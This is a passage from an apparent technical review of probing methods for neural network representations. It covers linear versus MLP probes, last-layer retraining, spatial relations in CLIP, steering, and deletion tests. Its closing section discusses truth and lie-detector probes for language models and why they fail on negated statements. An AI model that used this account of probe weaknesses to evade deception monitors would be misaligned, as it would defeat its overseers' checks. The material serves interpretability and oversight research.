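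They trained a small convolutional network to recognise fonts from 10,000 images of ten characters in ten fonts, withholding one font for each character. They then froze the network and trained linear probes to predict the font. A probe trained only on the character-font pairs the network had seen did much worse on the withheld pairs than on the familiar ones. When the probe's training data included the withheld pairs, the same kind of probe did well on both. The font was therefore linearly readable from the network's representation of the withheld pairs, even though the network had never seen them.

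The correlation in this design is weak. If each font is missing from exactly one character, the correlation between a withheld font and its character is about −0.11, compared with −0.5 for yellow and circle. The large gap may therefore come more from how the network represents new pairs than from a strong shortcut.

Del Rio and colleagues also treated each of the 100 pairs of font and character as a separate class. A probe trained without examples of the withheld pairs necessarily scored zero on them, but one trained with examples scored almost 100%. They blame the classifier for the original failure and conclude that the network's features would support generalisation to new pairs. But a probe that can recognise every pair separately could pass the font test by learning ten special cases, without finding a rule for fonts that holds across characters.

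A stricter test would add five of the ten withheld pairs to the training data and test the probe on the other five. Unlike a general rule, special cases learned for the first five pairs would not help with the rest. The paper's main text also does not explain how the withheld images were divided between retraining and testing. Any overlap would let the probe succeed by memorising its test images.

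### Last-layer retraining

Larger experiments of this kind came from attempts to repair classifiers. The last layer of an ordinary classifier is a linear probe on the layer before it, so replacing only the last layer amounts to retraining a probe. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network in the usual way on data with a spurious correlation. They then discarded its last layer and used logistic regression to fit a new one on a small dataset in which every combination of label and spurious feature was equally common.

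The experiments used four standard datasets. Waterbirds shows land and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds, and the two rare pairings make up 240 of its 4,795 training images. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and blond men are 1% of the data. In MultiNLI, it is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and words like "no" often accompany contradictions. In CivilComments, it is to detect toxic online comments, and the spurious feature is the mention of groups such as Christians or women.

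The table shows worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. For the two right-hand columns, the network's original training data contained no minority groups.

| Dataset | Usual training (%) | New last layer (%) | Training without minority groups (%) | New last layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 31.9 | 89.9 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 21.7 | 89.0 |
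| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 66.0 | 73.0 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 8.4 | 66.5 |

The networks trained without minority groups come closest to the yellow-circle case. On CelebA, a new linear layer raised accuracy from 21.7% to 89.0%, so most of the original error came from the old layer's training data. The gains on the two text datasets were smaller, so other causes, including the representation, may account for more of the error there.

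Retraining can also work less well on examples the network has already trained on. When Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the new layer to minority examples of this kind, worst-group accuracy on CelebA reached only 80.7%. A network can memorise its few minority examples, and their representations may then not be typical of new ones.

In another test, they changed the pictures without retraining anything. A Waterbirds classifier trained with a perfect correlation had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4% on ordinary pictures and 94% when plain grey replaced the background. They also found that the classifier's score for a whole picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, which resembles the additive codes discussed earlier.

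Kirichenko and colleagues started with networks already trained on large general collections of pictures or text. Without that pretraining, a new last layer raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 6.9% to only 53.9%. A pretrained encoder that had never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.7%. Much of the readable information about birds therefore came from pretraining. On CelebA, which has more training data, the method reached 85.0% even without pretraining.

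A new probe can also find information that the encoder did not learn from training on the task. Kirichenko and colleagues made images with an easy digit, 0 or 1, above a harder item that determined the label. When the two always agreed in training, the network relied on the easy digit and scored 0% on its worst group. When the harder item was a handwritten 7 or 9, a linear probe trained on balanced data identified it from the same network with about 99% accuracy. But a probe also reached 92.5% on a network trained only on the easy digits. When the harder items were clothes or vehicles, probes were not clearly more accurate on the network trained on both halves of the image than on the one trained only on the easy digits.

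*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports a similar baseline in a study of making networks forget a class of images. A linear probe recovered the class with 98.2% accuracy from the original network, and with 45.1% accuracy from a network trained without that class. Chance is 10% with ten classes, so accuracy well above chance may only mean that the encoder has useful general features.

### Whether balance is what helps

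In 2023, LaBonte and colleagues reported that retraining the last layer helped even when the new data were a random sample with the same imbalance as the original training set. This seemed to make success after retraining harder to interpret. If refitting the layer were enough on its own, that success would not show that the correlation had caused the failure.

In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why retraining the last layer works. They first suspected that representations of training images collapse onto class averages dominated by the majority groups, while those of new images do not, so a layer fitted to new images can find a better boundary. Their experiments did not support this, because the collapse did not seem to occur within the usual length of training and the retrained layer approached the maximum-margin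 boundary extremely slowly.

Group balance explained the results much better. Retraining on data with the same group balance as the original training data gave no improvement, while retraining on better-balanced data sharply raised worst-group accuracy. This supports the inference from retraining, because the improvement came from the change in the data.

Other follow-up work has tried to reduce the need for group labels, which are often expensive. Automatic feature reweighting, a method from 2023, weights each new example in proportion to

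exp(−γp̂),

where p̂ is the probability that the original classifier gave to the correct answer and γ controls how strongly the weights differ. There is a further correction for the size of each class. Minority examples tend to have a low p̂, so they receive more weight, and Hill and colleagues conclude that the method works mainly by balancing the groups indirectly. But it needs some minority examples to begin with. If the data contain no yellow circles, there is nothing to reweight.

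### Layers, and linear probes against MLPs

The last layer is not always the best place to put the probe. In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) trained linear probes on each layer of frozen networks, once with data like the networks' own training data and once with data from the shifted distribution they used to test the probes.

On Waterbirds, a linear probe trained on shifted data classified the birds equally well from the last two layers, with worst-group accuracies of 94.0% and 93.9%. With the original, biased training data, the probe reached 86.7% on the earlier layer and 79.4% on the later one, so the bias did more harm at the later layer. The differences were larger on CelebA. With the original training data, moving from the last layer to the best earlier one raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 82.0%, and from 20.8% to 46.0% on a version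 of CelebA with several spurious features.

An experimenter whose two probes both fail at one layer should therefore try other layers before collecting new data. However, Uselis and Oh chose the best layer using labelled examples from the shifted distribution, so their method still needs some of those examples. They also found that refitting the last layer to the original training data improved worst-group accuracy. This seems to conflict with the later result of Hill and colleagues, but the results may differ because Uselis and Oh used shifted examples to tune their probes.

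Uselis and Oh also compared linear probes with MLPs that had one hidden layer of 512 units, training both on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images altered by noise and other corruptions. Across four layers, two networks and two datasets, the MLP was more accurate in 13 of 16 comparisons. Its lead was 3.7 points in one of these and under 2 points in the rest.

A linear probe could therefore read nearly everything that the MLP could from these networks. The linear control requires this condition, which the β-VAE encoders on dSprites did not meet. But the comparison does not show whether MLPs are more prone to shortcuts, because it included only probes trained on the altered images. Testing that would require training both kinds of probe on both kinds of data. If balanced data helped the MLP much more than the linear probe, and the linear probe had already done well without it, a nonlinear shortcut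 would be the likely cause.

### Giving the probe the true factors

An older check instead keeps the restricted training data and replaces the representation with a perfect one. In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) tested 17 ways of training networks on dSprites, 3dshapes, MPI3D and a set of generated faces. For the disentanglement methods, they froze the encoder and trained an MLP to predict the factors from its output. The test images contained new combinations of the factor values seen in training, or values between or beyond them.

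Performance fell on most of these tests, and the MLP might have been at fault. Schott and colleagues therefore trained the same MLP directly on the true values of the factors, so that it had only to copy its input. They measured the result for each factor by

R² = 1 − (mean squared error)/(variance of the factor),

which is 1 for perfect predictions. They repeated the test with the signs of the inputs reversed, because some disentanglement methods can recover a factor only up to its sign. All 24 scores on the three standard image collections were at least 0.996.

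The MLP could have learned to exclude the missing combinations but did not, which is good evidence that the readout was not the bottleneck when the representation had this ideal form. Learned representations seldom have this form, and Schott and colleagues point out that the check does not cover factors that the encoder has stretched nonlinearly or mixed by a linear transformation. The MLP has to learn a more complicated rule to undo such changes, and that rule may fit the familiar combinations but be wrong for new ones.

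The task also differs from the yellow-circle test in ways that made it easier for the MLP. The MLP predicted numbers, and to get every size right it had to follow the size coordinate closely. A probe that answers yes or no only has to put each training example on the correct side of a boundary, so many more rules fit its data. Schott and colleagues also did not withhold any combinations involving shape, because shapes have no natural order. The check therefore does not cover the pairs of size and shape used in the 2023 experiment.

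### When balanced data do not exist

Sometimes researchers can create the missing examples, as they did when they retrained truth probes on negated statements. In other fields, such examples may be rare or impossible to obtain. *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) deals with two cell types that each had only three training examples. To find out whether the information was missing, the researchers trained a class-balanced linear probe on the test cells using cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on most of the cells and tests on the rest.

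The probe found information that the original classifiers had not used, and the paper concludes that classifier training was the main problem. It acknowledges that the probe measures how separable the cell types are within the test set, not how well a classifier trained on other data would generalise. Measuring both requires holding out some examples of the rare class from retraining and from the choice of settings.

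If there are no examples without the correlation, the experimenter can change the form of the probe instead. In *Support×Operation Factorization*, Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) edited pictures by applying one of three changes to one of three regions. They trained a probe to identify both the region and the change from the difference between the representations before and after the edit. They left one of the nine combinations out of training and tested the probe on it, then repeated this for the other eight.

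On an extended version of 3dshapes, with features from DINOv3, an MLP probe identified only 5.6% of the held-out edits, below the 11.1% expected by chance. A probe with a more suitable structure reached 87.4%. It gives each combination of region s and change o the score

E(s, o) = A(s) × π(s, o),

where A(s) measures how much the representation changed in that region and π(s, o) is the probability that the change was of type o. It uses the same small network to identify the change in every region, so what it learns about stripes on a wall can carry over to stripes on a floor.

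The MLP's failure was not evidence that the encoder lacked the information. But the better probe had the arrangement of the nine combinations built in, which accounted for much of its accuracy. On ordinary photographs, this structured probe scored 57.3% with an untrained encoder and 50.3% with raw pixels, while the MLP scored 4.9% with DINOv3. The structured probe scored only 45.2% on scenes from a different graphics program.

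### Information that the network does not use

A retrained probe shows that a linear rule can extract the property from the representation, but the network's own later layers may use a different rule. In the Waterbirds experiments, the representation contained the information about the bird, but the original last layer relied heavily on the background.

*A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) compared five training methods on Waterbirds, with ten networks for each, after matching them for accuracy on the main task. The methods differed sharply in how well a linear probe could read the background, but worst-group accuracy did not consistently rise or fall with this readability. To find out what information a network uses, an experimenter has to change that information inside the network and see whether the output changes, as researchers did with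 Othello-GPT.

### When the retrained probe also fails

Failure on balanced data is stronger evidence against the representation than failure on the original data, but it can still have other causes, such as a shortage of examples. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) tested how well a linear probe could detect gender information in a language model, using AUC, the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random positive example than to a random negative one. The AUC was 0.70 on a realistic set of texts in which about seven in ten sentences mentioned no demographic attribute. With the same model and type of probe, it was 0.55, statistically indistinguishable from guessing, on a sample of 100 sentences with even fewer mentions of demographic attributes.

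To check for this problem, the experimenter can retrain the probe on increasing amounts of balanced data. If accuracy on fresh examples is still rising at the largest amount, the probe needs more data. If accuracy has levelled off near chance, the experimenter can train an MLP on the same data. If the MLP succeeds, the representation encodes the information in a form that the linear probe cannot decode, such as the XOR code. If the MLP also levels off near chance, the information is more likely to be missing from that layer.

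## Studies of pretrained models in which both probes fail

In several 2026 studies of pretrained models, a linear probe did badly and an MLP did little better. The researchers concluded that the representation had lost the property or much of it. The scores resemble those in the 2023 experiment, but most of these studies ran the control in the opposite order.

### Two orders of the control

Mahon and colleagues added a linear probe after an MLP had failed, to check for a nonlinear shortcut. The newer studies start with a linear probe and, after it fails, add an MLP in case the model encodes the property nonlinearly, such as in an XOR code.

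The two arguments need opposite assumptions about the linear probe. Its failure can rule out a shortcut in the MLP only if a linear probe can read the property, which researchers doubt when they add an MLP after a linear probe fails. If the MLP also fails, they have some evidence that the linear probe's weakness was not the main problem, but they still don't know whether the MLP used a shortcut.

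In *The Geometric Alignment Tax*, Raju (2026) treats a representation as uninformative if a linear probe and an MLP both perform at chance. Both probes scored about 50% on ProtMamba, a model of protein sequences, and Raju calls its representations "informationally empty". This rule is too strong in general, because an MLP can miss information that is present, for example when it has too few training examples.

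Kavuri, Elenjical and Varma (2026) interpret a similar result more cautiously in *Anticipating Errors Before Generation*. They trained probes to recognise 23 kinds of mathematical misconception from only 565 examples. The linear probes succeeded, and MLPs did no better in 11 of 12 comparisons. They note that a larger probe or more data could still reveal nonlinear structure.

One way to test this is to vary the MLP's size. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) trains MLPs of many widths to predict a robot's progress on its task. It also trains them on shuffled labels, and it counts extra width as useful only if the gain on the true labels is significantly greater than the gain on the shuffled ones.

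An MLP probe that does better than the linear probe should also be compared with an MLP trained from scratch on the model's input. *Can phenotypic activity be predicted without experimental readouts?* (2026) used frozen models to predict the effects of chemical compounds on cells. With one model, CLOOME, replacing the linear probe with an MLP raised the AUC from 0.549 to 0.607 on one dataset. But an MLP trained from scratch on CLOOME's input, a list of structural features of the compound, reached 0.606. The MLP probe may therefore have learned to use the structural features itself, without help from CLOOME's training.

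### Spatial relations in CLIP

The most informative of these studies, *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (Garg and Shani, 2026), tested whether models that handle both images and text represent spatial relations, such as "on" and "beneath", in the captions they read. Garg and Shani built the captions from Visual Genome, a collection of pictures with labelled objects and relations. Most captions had five sentences, such as "A cup is on a table." Each edit to a caption changed only one relation, for example from "on" to "beneath".

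Garg and Shani trained a probe on the unedited captions only, then tested it on edited captions of other pictures. With 16 relations, their score is

(share of edited captions for which the probe names the new relation) − 1/16,

so 0 is chance and 0.938 is the maximum. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of probe on word counts, which record how often each word occurs in the caption but not the order. The new relation word is in the edited caption, so a representation that preserved the words should do at least as well as this baseline.

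The main results are for CLIP, whose text encoder condenses the caption into one vector. Garg and Shani read this vector at the end-of-text token. The scores below come from one split of the data, whose test set contains 242 edited captions.

| Representation | Linear probe | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, layer 2 | +0.045 | +0.214 |
| CLIP, layer 12 (last) | +0.066 | +0.086 |
| Word counts | +0.359 | +0.218 |

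The MLP decoded the relation from layer 2 about as well as from word counts, while the linear probe decoded very little. The linear result alone would have suggested that the relation was nearly missing at that layer. By layer 10 the MLP's advantage had disappeared, so the late failure is harder to attribute to the choice of a linear probe.

The MLP also did worse than the linear probe on word counts, perhaps because it had only 1,196 training captions. The fairer baseline for the MLP is therefore +0.218. Its last-layer score of +0.086 is still well below that.

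These data contained a shortcut, because the objects in a sentence partly predict the relation (a cup is more often on a table than beneath it), and an edit changes the relation but not the objects. The CLIP probe and the word-count probe chose the old relation more often than chance, by 8 and 12 percentage points respectively. But the word-count probe still scored far higher on the new relation, so the shortcut in the training data did not make failure inevitable.

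CLIP might have made the objects more prominent than the relation, which would strengthen the shortcut for a probe on its representation. The results on unedited captions make this unlikely to be the main cause of the linear probe's failure. The objects in those captions predicted the relation as well as they did in training, yet the linear probe on CLIP named the right relation only 24% of the time, compared with 63% for the one on word counts. If the probe on CLIP was relying on the objects, its low accuracy suggests they were a poor guide, and training would have favoured the relation itself if a linear probe could read it. We would need the MLP's accuracy on unedited captions to extend this argument to the MLP.

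The shortcut may explain some of the linear probe's few successes. In one test set, the probe identified the original relation in 50 captions. After the edit, it switched to the new relation in 4 of them and kept the old one in 35.

The method itself worked for colours. When Garg and Shani changed a colour word instead, the linear probe on CLIP's last layer averaged +0.312 over five splits of the data, close to the word-count baseline of +0.332.

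### The same information at another position

Garg and Shani then moved the probe from the end of the caption to the relation word. Averaged over the same five divisions, the linear probe scored +0.930 there, compared with +0.070 at the end of the caption and +0.372 for word counts. So the last layer contained the relation, but the vector that summarises the caption had lost most of it. The failure of both probes at the end of the caption therefore supports a conclusion about that vector, but not about the whole encoder.

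The vector loses less information when it has less text to encode. When Garg and Shani reduced each caption to the edited sentence, the linear probe's score at the end of the caption rose to +0.487, compared with the maximum of +0.938 for word counts. Averaging the vectors for all the words in the sentence raised the probe's score to +0.702. With full captions, averaging helped little, giving a score of +0.093.

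The choice of labels also affects the scores. After Garg and Shani merged near-synonyms such as "below", "beneath" and "under", CLIP's score on full captions rose to +0.227, while the word-count score hardly changed, at +0.375. Some of the apparent loss was therefore a loss of distinctions between near-synonyms.

The high score at the relation word also doesn't show that CLIP represents which object is underneath, because a probe can recognise "beneath" at that position from the word's identity alone. In a separate test, Garg and Shani swapped the two objects in a sentence and kept the same words. A linear probe at the end of the caption distinguished original sentences from swapped ones only 57.4% of the time, where chance is 50%. Even this small success may be partly because "cup on table" is more plausible than "table on cup".

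### Intense storms in TC-Bench

Yao, Polesello and colleagues (2026), in *The Perception-Physics Paradox*, studied a milder failure, in which the probes became less accurate but stayed above chance. Their dataset, TC-Bench, contains infrared satellite images of tropical cyclones from 1980 to 2024. The probes predicted the air pressure at a storm's centre, which is lower in stronger storms. Yao and colleagues call a storm intense if this pressure is below 980 hectopascals and moderate otherwise.

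They measured the error by

|predicted pressure − true pressure| / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of pressure across the dataset. An error of 1 is roughly what a probe would get by always predicting the mean. Linear probes on every image model they tested were less accurate on intense storms. They then trained two nonlinear probes, an MLP and a small transformer, on DINOv3, the image model that had done best with a linear probe. They also tried linear probes on models pretrained on video.

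| Frozen model | Probe | Error on moderate storms | Error on intense storms |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | MLP | 0.382 | 0.473 |
| DINOv3 | Transformer | 0.284 | 0.503 |
| VideoMAE | Linear | 0.333 | 0.434 |
| V-JEPA2 | Linear | 0.235 | 0.334 |
| X-CLIP | Linear | 0.251 | 0.353 |

The more flexible probes did not remove the gap. The transformer was much more accurate than the MLP on moderate storms but no better on intense ones. DINOv3 may have lost the details that distinguish one intense storm from another, but the same results could also arise if a flexible probe learned a rule that works only for moderate storms. A shortage of intense examples is an unlikely explanation, because Yao and colleagues balanced the two kinds of storm in their data. Training a separate probe on intense storms alone would test whether including moderate storms in the training data hurt accuracy on intense ones.

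Pressure might also be harder to judge from any image when the storm is intense. To check this, Yao and colleagues trained an ordinary image network from scratch to predict pressure. Its mean error on intense storms was 0.4, lower than the DINOv3 probes' errors, so the images contain usable information about pressure. The comparison is approximate, because they divided this network's errors by the standard deviation of its own test set. The network's error on moderate storms also matters, because it may have a similar gap between the two kinds of storm. V-JEPA2's error of 0.334 also suggests that a frozen model can retain much of this information, although V-JEPA2 has the advantage of taking several frames as input.

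The study's most unusual evidence comes from the geometry of the representation. Yao and colleagues grouped storms by pressure and examined how DINOv3's vectors varied, without training a probe. The direction along which the vectors varied most followed pressure among moderate storms, but much less so among intense ones. The average distance between vectors also shrank. Finally, they estimated how many directions contributed substantially to the variation within each group, using

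d = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction. If ten directions vary equally, d is 10, and if one direction accounts for nearly all the variance, d is close to 1. It fell by about 60% for intense storms.

A probe's shortcut cannot have caused these changes, because no probe was used. But the measures cover all the variation in the vectors, and most of that variation may be unrelated to pressure. Halving every vector would halve the distances without destroying any information. The number of active directions could fall because intense storms look alike, with a clear eye ringed by cloud. The weaker link between pressure and the main direction is more relevant, although a probe could still read pressure from other directions.

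Yao and colleagues explicitly leave open whether nonlinear probes can recover useful physical information. They call a representation well aligned if a single linear rule can recover the physical quantities from it at every intensity. Their results are good evidence that DINOv3 falls short of this standard, but weaker evidence that the information is missing from its representation.

### Answers that steering produces but probes cannot read

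Nadaf's study of function vectors gives a reason not to conclude from an MLP probe's failure that the model can't do a task. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested six language models on 12 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, for a total of 72 model-task pairs. For each task, Nadaf took the average activation on inputs with worked examples and subtracted the average on inputs without them. Adding a multiple of this difference, called the function vector, to the activation at the end of a prompt often made the model produce the right answer.

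Nadaf tried to read the same answers from the model's activations with three decoders. The logit lens applies the model's output layer to an earlier activation, and the tuned lens does the same after rescaling and shifting each coordinate. The third decoder was an MLP with 1,024 hidden units. A decoder passed if the correct token was among its ten highest-ranked tokens at least 10% of the time. The MLP also had to beat a copy trained on shuffled answers by at least 5 points, a control from Hewitt and Liang.

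In 10 pairs, steering worked but the logit lens failed. The MLP decoded the answer in five of these, and no decoder recovered it in the other five.

| Model | Task | Logit lens | MLP | MLP, shuffled answers | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base | First letter | 0.000 | 0.331 | 0.309 | 0.46 |
| Llama base | Object colour | 0.024 | 0.824 | 0.882 | 0.48 |
| Gemma instruct | Object colour | 0.059 | 0.882 | 0.934 | 0.90 |
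| Mistral instruct | Object colour | 0.071 | 0.882 | 0.985 | 0.88 |
| Mistral instruct | Synonym | 0.091 | 0.049 | 0.042 | 0.44 |

The paper's text gives the range of steering accuracies as 0.46 to 0.90, but its detailed results include 0.44 for the synonym task.

In the colour task, the MLP had almost no chance of passing because there were only about eight colours and the score allowed ten guesses. A probe could usually be right by listing the common colours every time, whatever the object, and so could its copy trained on shuffled answers. The MLP failed this test even on the Gemma base model, where the logit lens found the right colour 72.9% of the time.

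The synonym result is weak for a different reason. Nadaf tested the MLP on words outside its training data, so many of the correct synonyms had probably never appeared as training answers. The past-tense results suggest that this can be a serious problem, since in both Mistral models the logit lens always had the correct past tense among its top ten and the MLP never did.

The first-letter task on the Llama base model is the best candidate for a real case. Even there, the MLP beat its shuffled copy by 2.2 points, or about three of roughly 136 test prompts, and the scoring favoured steering. A steered answer counted as correct if the letter appeared anywhere in up to three generated tokens, while a decoder had to rank one particular token highly. The five cases are therefore better evidence that these decoders can miss an answer than that no decoder could find it.

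### What "absent" can mean

The decoders also read the activations before Nadaf added the function vector. Steering changed those activations, and the later layers then processed the changed versions. The answer may not have been present at any layer until then, in which case the probe results correctly indicated that it was absent.

But the function vector could not have supplied the answer by itself. Nadaf added the same vector for every word in a task, and one vector cannot contain the first letter of each word. The model must have combined the vector with information it already had about the particular word and with what it had learned about spelling. Before steering, the model may have been missing only the finished answer.

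As in CLIP, the information about the word may also have been missing at the position the decoders read but available at another. Nadaf added the vector at the last token of the prompt, and a language model's later layers can retrieve information from earlier tokens.

After steering, the logit lens gave different results in different models. For object colours in the Mistral instruct model, the score rose from 0.012 to 0.918, so the answer became easy to read once the vector was present. For first letters in the Llama base model, the score never exceeded 0.035.

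### Interventions as a check on decoding

Failed steering is harder to interpret than successful steering, which shows that a model can produce an answer under the intervention. *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports the reverse of Nadaf's pattern, with a linear probe succeeding but steering failing in a Gemma model. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026), steering generally worked best at an earlier layer than the one where probes were most accurate, so steering at the best layer for probing may have little effect.

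The intervention needs its own controls. Han and colleagues also tried to steer the answers they had been probing for, but their setup failed a validity check they had set in advance. They called the result uninterpretable and drew no causal conclusion.

Another approach is to remove information, often by deleting the single direction that a linear probe uses, and then measure the model's accuracy. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this deletion usually leaves the information in place. In one task, a small Mamba network had to track whether the number of ones so far in a string of bits was even or odd. Probe accuracy was 98.7% before the deletion, and a new probe reached 98.8% after it. Information can survive the deletion if, for example, a representation stores the same value twice, as (y, y), and only the first copy is deleted.

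Jiang therefore kept deleting directions and retraining the probe until its accuracy was near chance or the deletions reached a set limit, and deleted the same number of random directions as a control. Jiang tested five kinds of network on the bit-counting task and a similar one, making ten combinations. In nine of these, deleting the probe directions removed 78 to 98% of the network's above-chance accuracy, while deleting random directions removed at most 3.9%. The networks evidently depended on the probe directions, although deleting only one had made them look unimportant.

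One run shows that a linear probe's failure doesn't prove the information is absent. After Jiang deleted 23 directions from a Mamba network, a new linear probe was only 51.4% accurate, with chance at 50%, but the network still solved the task as well as before. The deletions removed only what linear probes could read, so the network may have used a nonlinear trace that remained.

### Which explanation each check excludes

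The extra checks in these studies answer different objections, so passing one does not make the others unnecessary.

| Check | Explanation it can exclude | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline on the input | The input or training labels make the task impossible | Whether the encoder lost the information or the probe missed it |
| Another read-out position | The information is missing from the whole network | Why the probe fails at the first position |
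| Geometry without a probe | The probe's training caused the entire effect | Whether the lost variation concerned the property |
| Successful steering | The model cannot produce the answer | Whether the answer was present before steering |
| Deletion with a random control | Any deletion of that size would do the same damage | Whether the network also uses a nonlinear code |

None of these checks directly tests whether the MLP learned a nonlinear shortcut. A direct test would require retraining both probes on balanced data. For CLIP, Garg and Shani's edited captions already provide much of that data, because they pair the same objects with different relations. Adding some of them to the training set and testing on captions of other pictures would weaken the link between objects and relations.

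## Truth and deception probes in language models

Researchers studying truth in language models have run the kind of retraining test that the CLIP study lacks. In 2023, probes that could recognise true statements failed on statements containing "not", which seemed to show that the probes had never measured truth. Later studies explained much of the failure, so we can compare that first conclusion with what the representations were later found to contain.

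### The failure on negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, asked whether a probe can measure what a language model believes. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes, MLPs trained to tell true statements from false ones, and applied them to LLaMA 30b, which has 60 layers. Each probe had hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units and read the activations at the last token before the full stop.

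The training statements covered topics such as cities, animals and inventions. Levinstein and Herrmann tested the probes on a topic left out of training, then on negated statements from that topic, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so random guessing would be about 50% accurate.

| Layer | Scientific facts (%) | Negated facts (%) | Negated facts, some negations in training (%) |
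|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (last) | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |
| 56 | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| 52 | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |

For the last column, the training data also included the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies.

The probes trained without negations did worse than chance on negated facts. A probe that ignored "not" would be wrong about a negated statement whenever it was right about the original, so its accuracy would be only 17 to 19%. The probes did better than that, so the word "not" changed some of their answers, but too few to bring their accuracy up to chance.

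Levinstein and Herrmann also tried contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that needs no labels. A CCS probe p receives a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, and training minimises the average of

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when one of them is near zero. A truth probe would satisfy both conditions, but so would a probe that only detects "not". On the last layer, the probe's accuracy was 55%. Its average output was 0.97 for affirmative statements and 0.04 for negated ones, although only about half of each were true.

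Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the supervised probes had probably learned a feature that merely accompanies truth in the training data, such as "true and contains no negation". They expected more negated examples to produce better probes, but doubted that any set of reliably labelled statements could rule out every such feature.

### Training on statements and their negations

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained linear probes on three LLaMA-2 models. They trained some probes on 1,496 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and others on the same statements plus their negations. The probes trained with negations were more accurate on other kinds of statement, mainly because they did better on negated statements about the meanings of Spanish words. This transfer from cities to vocabulary suggests that the two topics share a direction for truth.

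Marks and Tegmark explain the improvement with two features: truth and close association, such as that between Paris and France. Both features agree with the label in affirmative statements, so a probe trained only on those statements cannot separate them. In negated statements, truth still agrees with the label but association tends to disagree with it, so training on both kinds of statement penalises a probe for relying on association.

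The probability a model assigns to a sentence can mislead a probe in the same way. In LLaMA-2-70B, this probability correlated with truth at 0.85 for the statements about cities and at −0.63 for their negations, because the model assigns a high probability to "France" even after "The city of Paris is not in".

Adding negations to the probes' training data also gave directions with more influence on the model's answers. Marks and Tegmark added each probe's direction to the activations for false statements about Spanish words, then measured how far the model's answers moved towards those it gave for true statements. In the 13B model, the direction from logistic regression closed 13% of the gap when the probe had learned only from affirmative statements about cities, and 33% when it had also learned from their negations. For difference-of-means probes, the figures were 77% and 85%. However,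 adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements made the directions less effective in the same model, which surprised Marks and Tegmark.

### Two directions for truth

The directions that separate true from false statements changed from layer to layer. In LLaMA-2-13B, the directions for affirmative and negated statements about cities were opposite in the early layers, roughly at right angles in the middle layers, and aligned in later layers.

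Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, describe this structure with two directions. A general direction separates true from false statements whether or not they contain a negation. A second, polarity-dependent direction flips sign between affirmative and negated statements. They found both directions in several models, including Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B.

The account can be written as a small formula. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Leaving out everything else that the representation encodes,

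h = τ t_G + τp t_P,

where t_G is the general direction and t_P the polarity-dependent one. For affirmative statements, this becomes τ(t_G + t_P). The two contributions always have the same sign, so the training data cannot show which of them is truth. A difference-of-means probe learns weights proportional to their sum, t_G + t_P.

For negated statements, the representation is τ(t_G − t_P). If the two directions are at right angles, the probe's scores are proportional to

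- τ(|t_G|² + |t_P|²) for affirmative statements
- τ(|t_G|² − |t_P|²) for negated statements.

The probe still works on negated statements if t_G is longer than t_P, though with a smaller margin. If the two are equally long, its accuracy on negated statements is at chance. If t_P is longer, the probe labels true negated statements false and false ones true. The next table shows this last case, with lengths of 1 for t_G and 2 for t_P.

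| Statement | General coordinate | Polarity-dependent coordinate | Score, affirmative training | Score, training on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | +1 | +2 | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Australia (false) | −1 | −2 | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Australia (true) | +1 | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −1 | +2 | 3 | −1 |

Truth has its own coordinate in this example, and a linear probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements classifies them without error, but one trained only on affirmative statements gets every negated statement wrong. An MLP trained on the same affirmative statements has no more information about which coordinate to use than the linear probe, so it can fail in the same way. If it does, both probes have used a linear shortcut, which the linear control cannot rule out.

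The earlier argument about XORs in language models applies here, with polarity as the feature that never varies in training and τp as the product. In an online discussion of *Truth is Universal*, a reader asked whether the general direction might be a combination of features that would fail on, say, French text. The researchers agreed that this was possible, but pointed out that the direction had generalised to new topics, new types of statement and realistic lies.

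In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) followed the two directions through the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Linear probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the probes' AUC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, so they ranked nearly every true statement below the false ones. By the middle layers, probes trained the same way generalised well to negated statements.

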